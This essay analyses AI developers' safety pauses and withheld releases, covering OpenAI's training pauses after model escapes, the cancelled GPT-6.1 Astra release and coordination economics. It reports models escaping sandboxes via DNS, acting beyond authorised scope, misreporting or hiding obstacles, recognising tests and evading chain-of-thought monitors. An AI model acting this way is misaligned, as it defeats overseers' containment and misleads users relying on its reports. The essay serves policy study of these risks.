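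Anthropic defended the change by describing a developer that pauses to add safety measures while others carry on. That concern is reasonable because OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about a month, so a pause by Anthropic alone would not have delayed that ability for long. Anthropic also requires extra approval for any Risk Report that relies on this argument.

However, a rule that depends on having a lead will rarely apply, because only one company can be far ahead of all the others, and in a close race none is. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that Epoch AI's index of general ability put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "neck and neck" in November. If both companies had such a rule, neither would have had to pause then, however dangerous its model was. Anthropic also has to judge its own lead without seeing everything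 its rivals are building.

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in the eight months after the newsletter Transformer covered the change in an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses*, so the title was premature. But OpenAI itself decided when to end each pause. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, argued in September that the leading developers were not doing enough to manage the risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

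### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The company stopped some training for two weeks and stopped running its leading models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It assessed each piece of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting for more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

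The second pause began after another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the affected work if they couldn't rule out a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, so it apparently missed its own target by about two hours.

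OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This system would have helped little on 20 September if staff spent most of the delay deciding whether to give the order.

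The competition argument is weak against pauses like these. Some of the danger came from OpenAI's own training runs, and stopping them removed that danger whatever other companies were doing. A careless rival could still cause a separate accident, but that would not improve OpenAI's containment.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. This was a different model from the one that escaped on 20 September.

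In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking for permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It also failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which might explain part of the problem, since a model that learns to keep working around obstacles could also work around a missing permission.

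This is a clear case of a developer withholding a finished model for safety reasons. The argument for withholding also applies well here, because the fault could hurt customers who didn't intend to misuse the model.

### What had changed by November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described changes to the company's process since July. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training system. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and has introduced safety cases. The process is very new, as OpenAI was still calling safety cases an "aspirational north star"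 in late September, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The test results are less reassuring than the changes to the process. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a page on "blocker deception". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains this term as hiding or misrepresenting an obstacle that stops the model from completing a task. The table lists the main safety findings that Mowshowitz quotes from the card.

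| Behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially of work as an agent | Similar to GPT-6 Astra |
| Reporting known obstacles | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave them out |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Got worse, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses |
| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra |
| Evading monitors that read its chain of thought | Better at it than GPT-6 Astra in some tests |

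OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, then released a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of such reporting. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than the released model, OpenAI may have judged that better monitoring made up for the weakness, or it may have lowered its standard. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which of these happened, because it includes neither GPT-6.1 Astra's score nor the score a model needs to pass. Bloomberg (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hurry but doesn't show that it did.

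The comparison also depends on how safe GPT-6 Astra was. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets without being asked to. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaves similarly, it still needs strong outer safeguards.

Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. But an OpenAI study found that models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when observed. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. Although the study covered only some kinds of behaviour,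 it suggests that OpenAI should take GPT-6.2 Astra's worse score on reporting obstacles seriously.

OpenAI tightened some conditions. At launch, it planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group in its Daybreak programme. It also expanded monitoring for misbehaviour. These steps address hacking more directly than they address incomplete reports from the model. A lawyer who relies on such a report may never learn that the model failed to open one of the files.

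### What the delay cost

Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. If those savings held in practice, a laboratory that spent $30,000 a month on GPT-6 Astra could have saved over $20,000 of that.

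That probably overstates what customers lost because of the delay. OpenAI chose the tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have offered only part of the improvement. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI also continued to work on related models, and published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

The pauses in training had a separate drawback. By August, OpenAI's stricter security had required substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The new monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the model activity it covers, and this extra computing is still needed after a pause ends.

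OpenAI's rivals did not wait. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Yet OpenAI was level with Anthropic on Epoch's index afterwards, and Bloomberg reported that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A delay of a few weeks clearly did not let any rival dominate. This is weak evidence about a year-long halt, which might cause a company to lose its best customers and staff.

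### Avoidance or postponement

OpenAI avoided the risks of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but only postponed those of releasing a more capable Astra. The company says it held the model back when it needed "more time" to meet its safety standards. Supporters of a fixed limit don't oppose postponement, but they would object that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the risk had fallen far enough.

A short delay can still be worthwhile if its effects last long enough. Suppose a new model would provide 20 units a month more than the old one, but has a fault that adds 0.05 percentage points to the monthly chance of the 20,000-unit loss, or 10 units of expected loss a month. A six-week delay to fix the fault gives up 30 units of benefit. It prevents 10 units of expected loss for each month that customers would otherwise have used the faulty model, so the delay is worthwhile if they would have used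 it for more than three months.

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its leading model after 75 days. If the faulty model in the example lasted that long, the delay would prevent only about 25 units of loss, not quite enough to justify it. But if the fix also worked in the next model, and that model lasted another 75 days, the delay would prevent about 50 units. Most of the value of postponing a release therefore comes from improvements that carry over to later models. OpenAI's stronger containment and monitoring will probably carry over, but GPT-6.2 Astra's record on reporting obstacles suggests that improvements in a model's own behaviour do so less reliably.

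### What coordinated pacing would change

On 31 August, Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate on safety and the pace of development. On 3 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said developers must be willing to slow down or stop scaling up their models when they are not confident enough that the models are safe (The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). In a policy paper, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to seek compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

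The flaw-finding example shows why developers could reduce risk more by coordinating than one could by acting alone. The table assumes that the two developers' limited releases serve different users and each add 0.1 points of risk. It leaves out any further reduction in risk from repairs when neither model is on general release.

| | Monthly benefit | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Net value |
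|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival releases generally, developer withholds | 100 | 1% | 200 | −100 |
| Rival releases generally, developer limits release | 130 | 1% | 200 | −70 |
| Both limit release | 60 | 0.2% | 40 | +20 |
| Both withhold | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The developer improves the result by 30 units if it chooses limited release over withholding. Persuading the rival to limit its release as well would improve it by another 90. Even with both releases limited, the chance of the loss would be four times the 0.05% ceiling. The two companies would have to improve their safeguards or withhold both models to meet that ceiling.

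The rival would lose income under this agreement, so it might refuse or cheat. In the table for developers A and B, each gains 10 units by releasing while the other waits. An agreement about releases is easy to check because a release is public, but a company can train a model in secret. If inspectors had a one in four chance of finding a forbidden training run, the penalty would have to exceed 40 units to outweigh a gain of 10. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and evaluators in that position could raise the chance of discovery if their terms let them see all large training runs.

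Competitors that agree to delay their products may also break competition law, so they might need a government's permission. That would have been hard to ask for in September, when President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said the companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Other opponents of restrictions argued that they could let China overtake the United States.

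The objection that Chinese developers would catch up is stronger against a long pause than a short one. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A joint six-week pause by American companies would use up part of that lead, and a year-long pause could use up all of it. Chinese developers might slow down too if they learn partly from American models, but nobody knows by how much. American companies would therefore need an agreement that included China for a long pause.

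Companies could start with common rules about when to stop. OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September and invited comments from other developers. The guidelines recommend tracking whether a model recognises tests, with thresholds that block further progress, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. If Anthropic and Google adopted the same thresholds and let outside evaluators check them, a company that stopped a run would know that its rivals had to stop at the same point.
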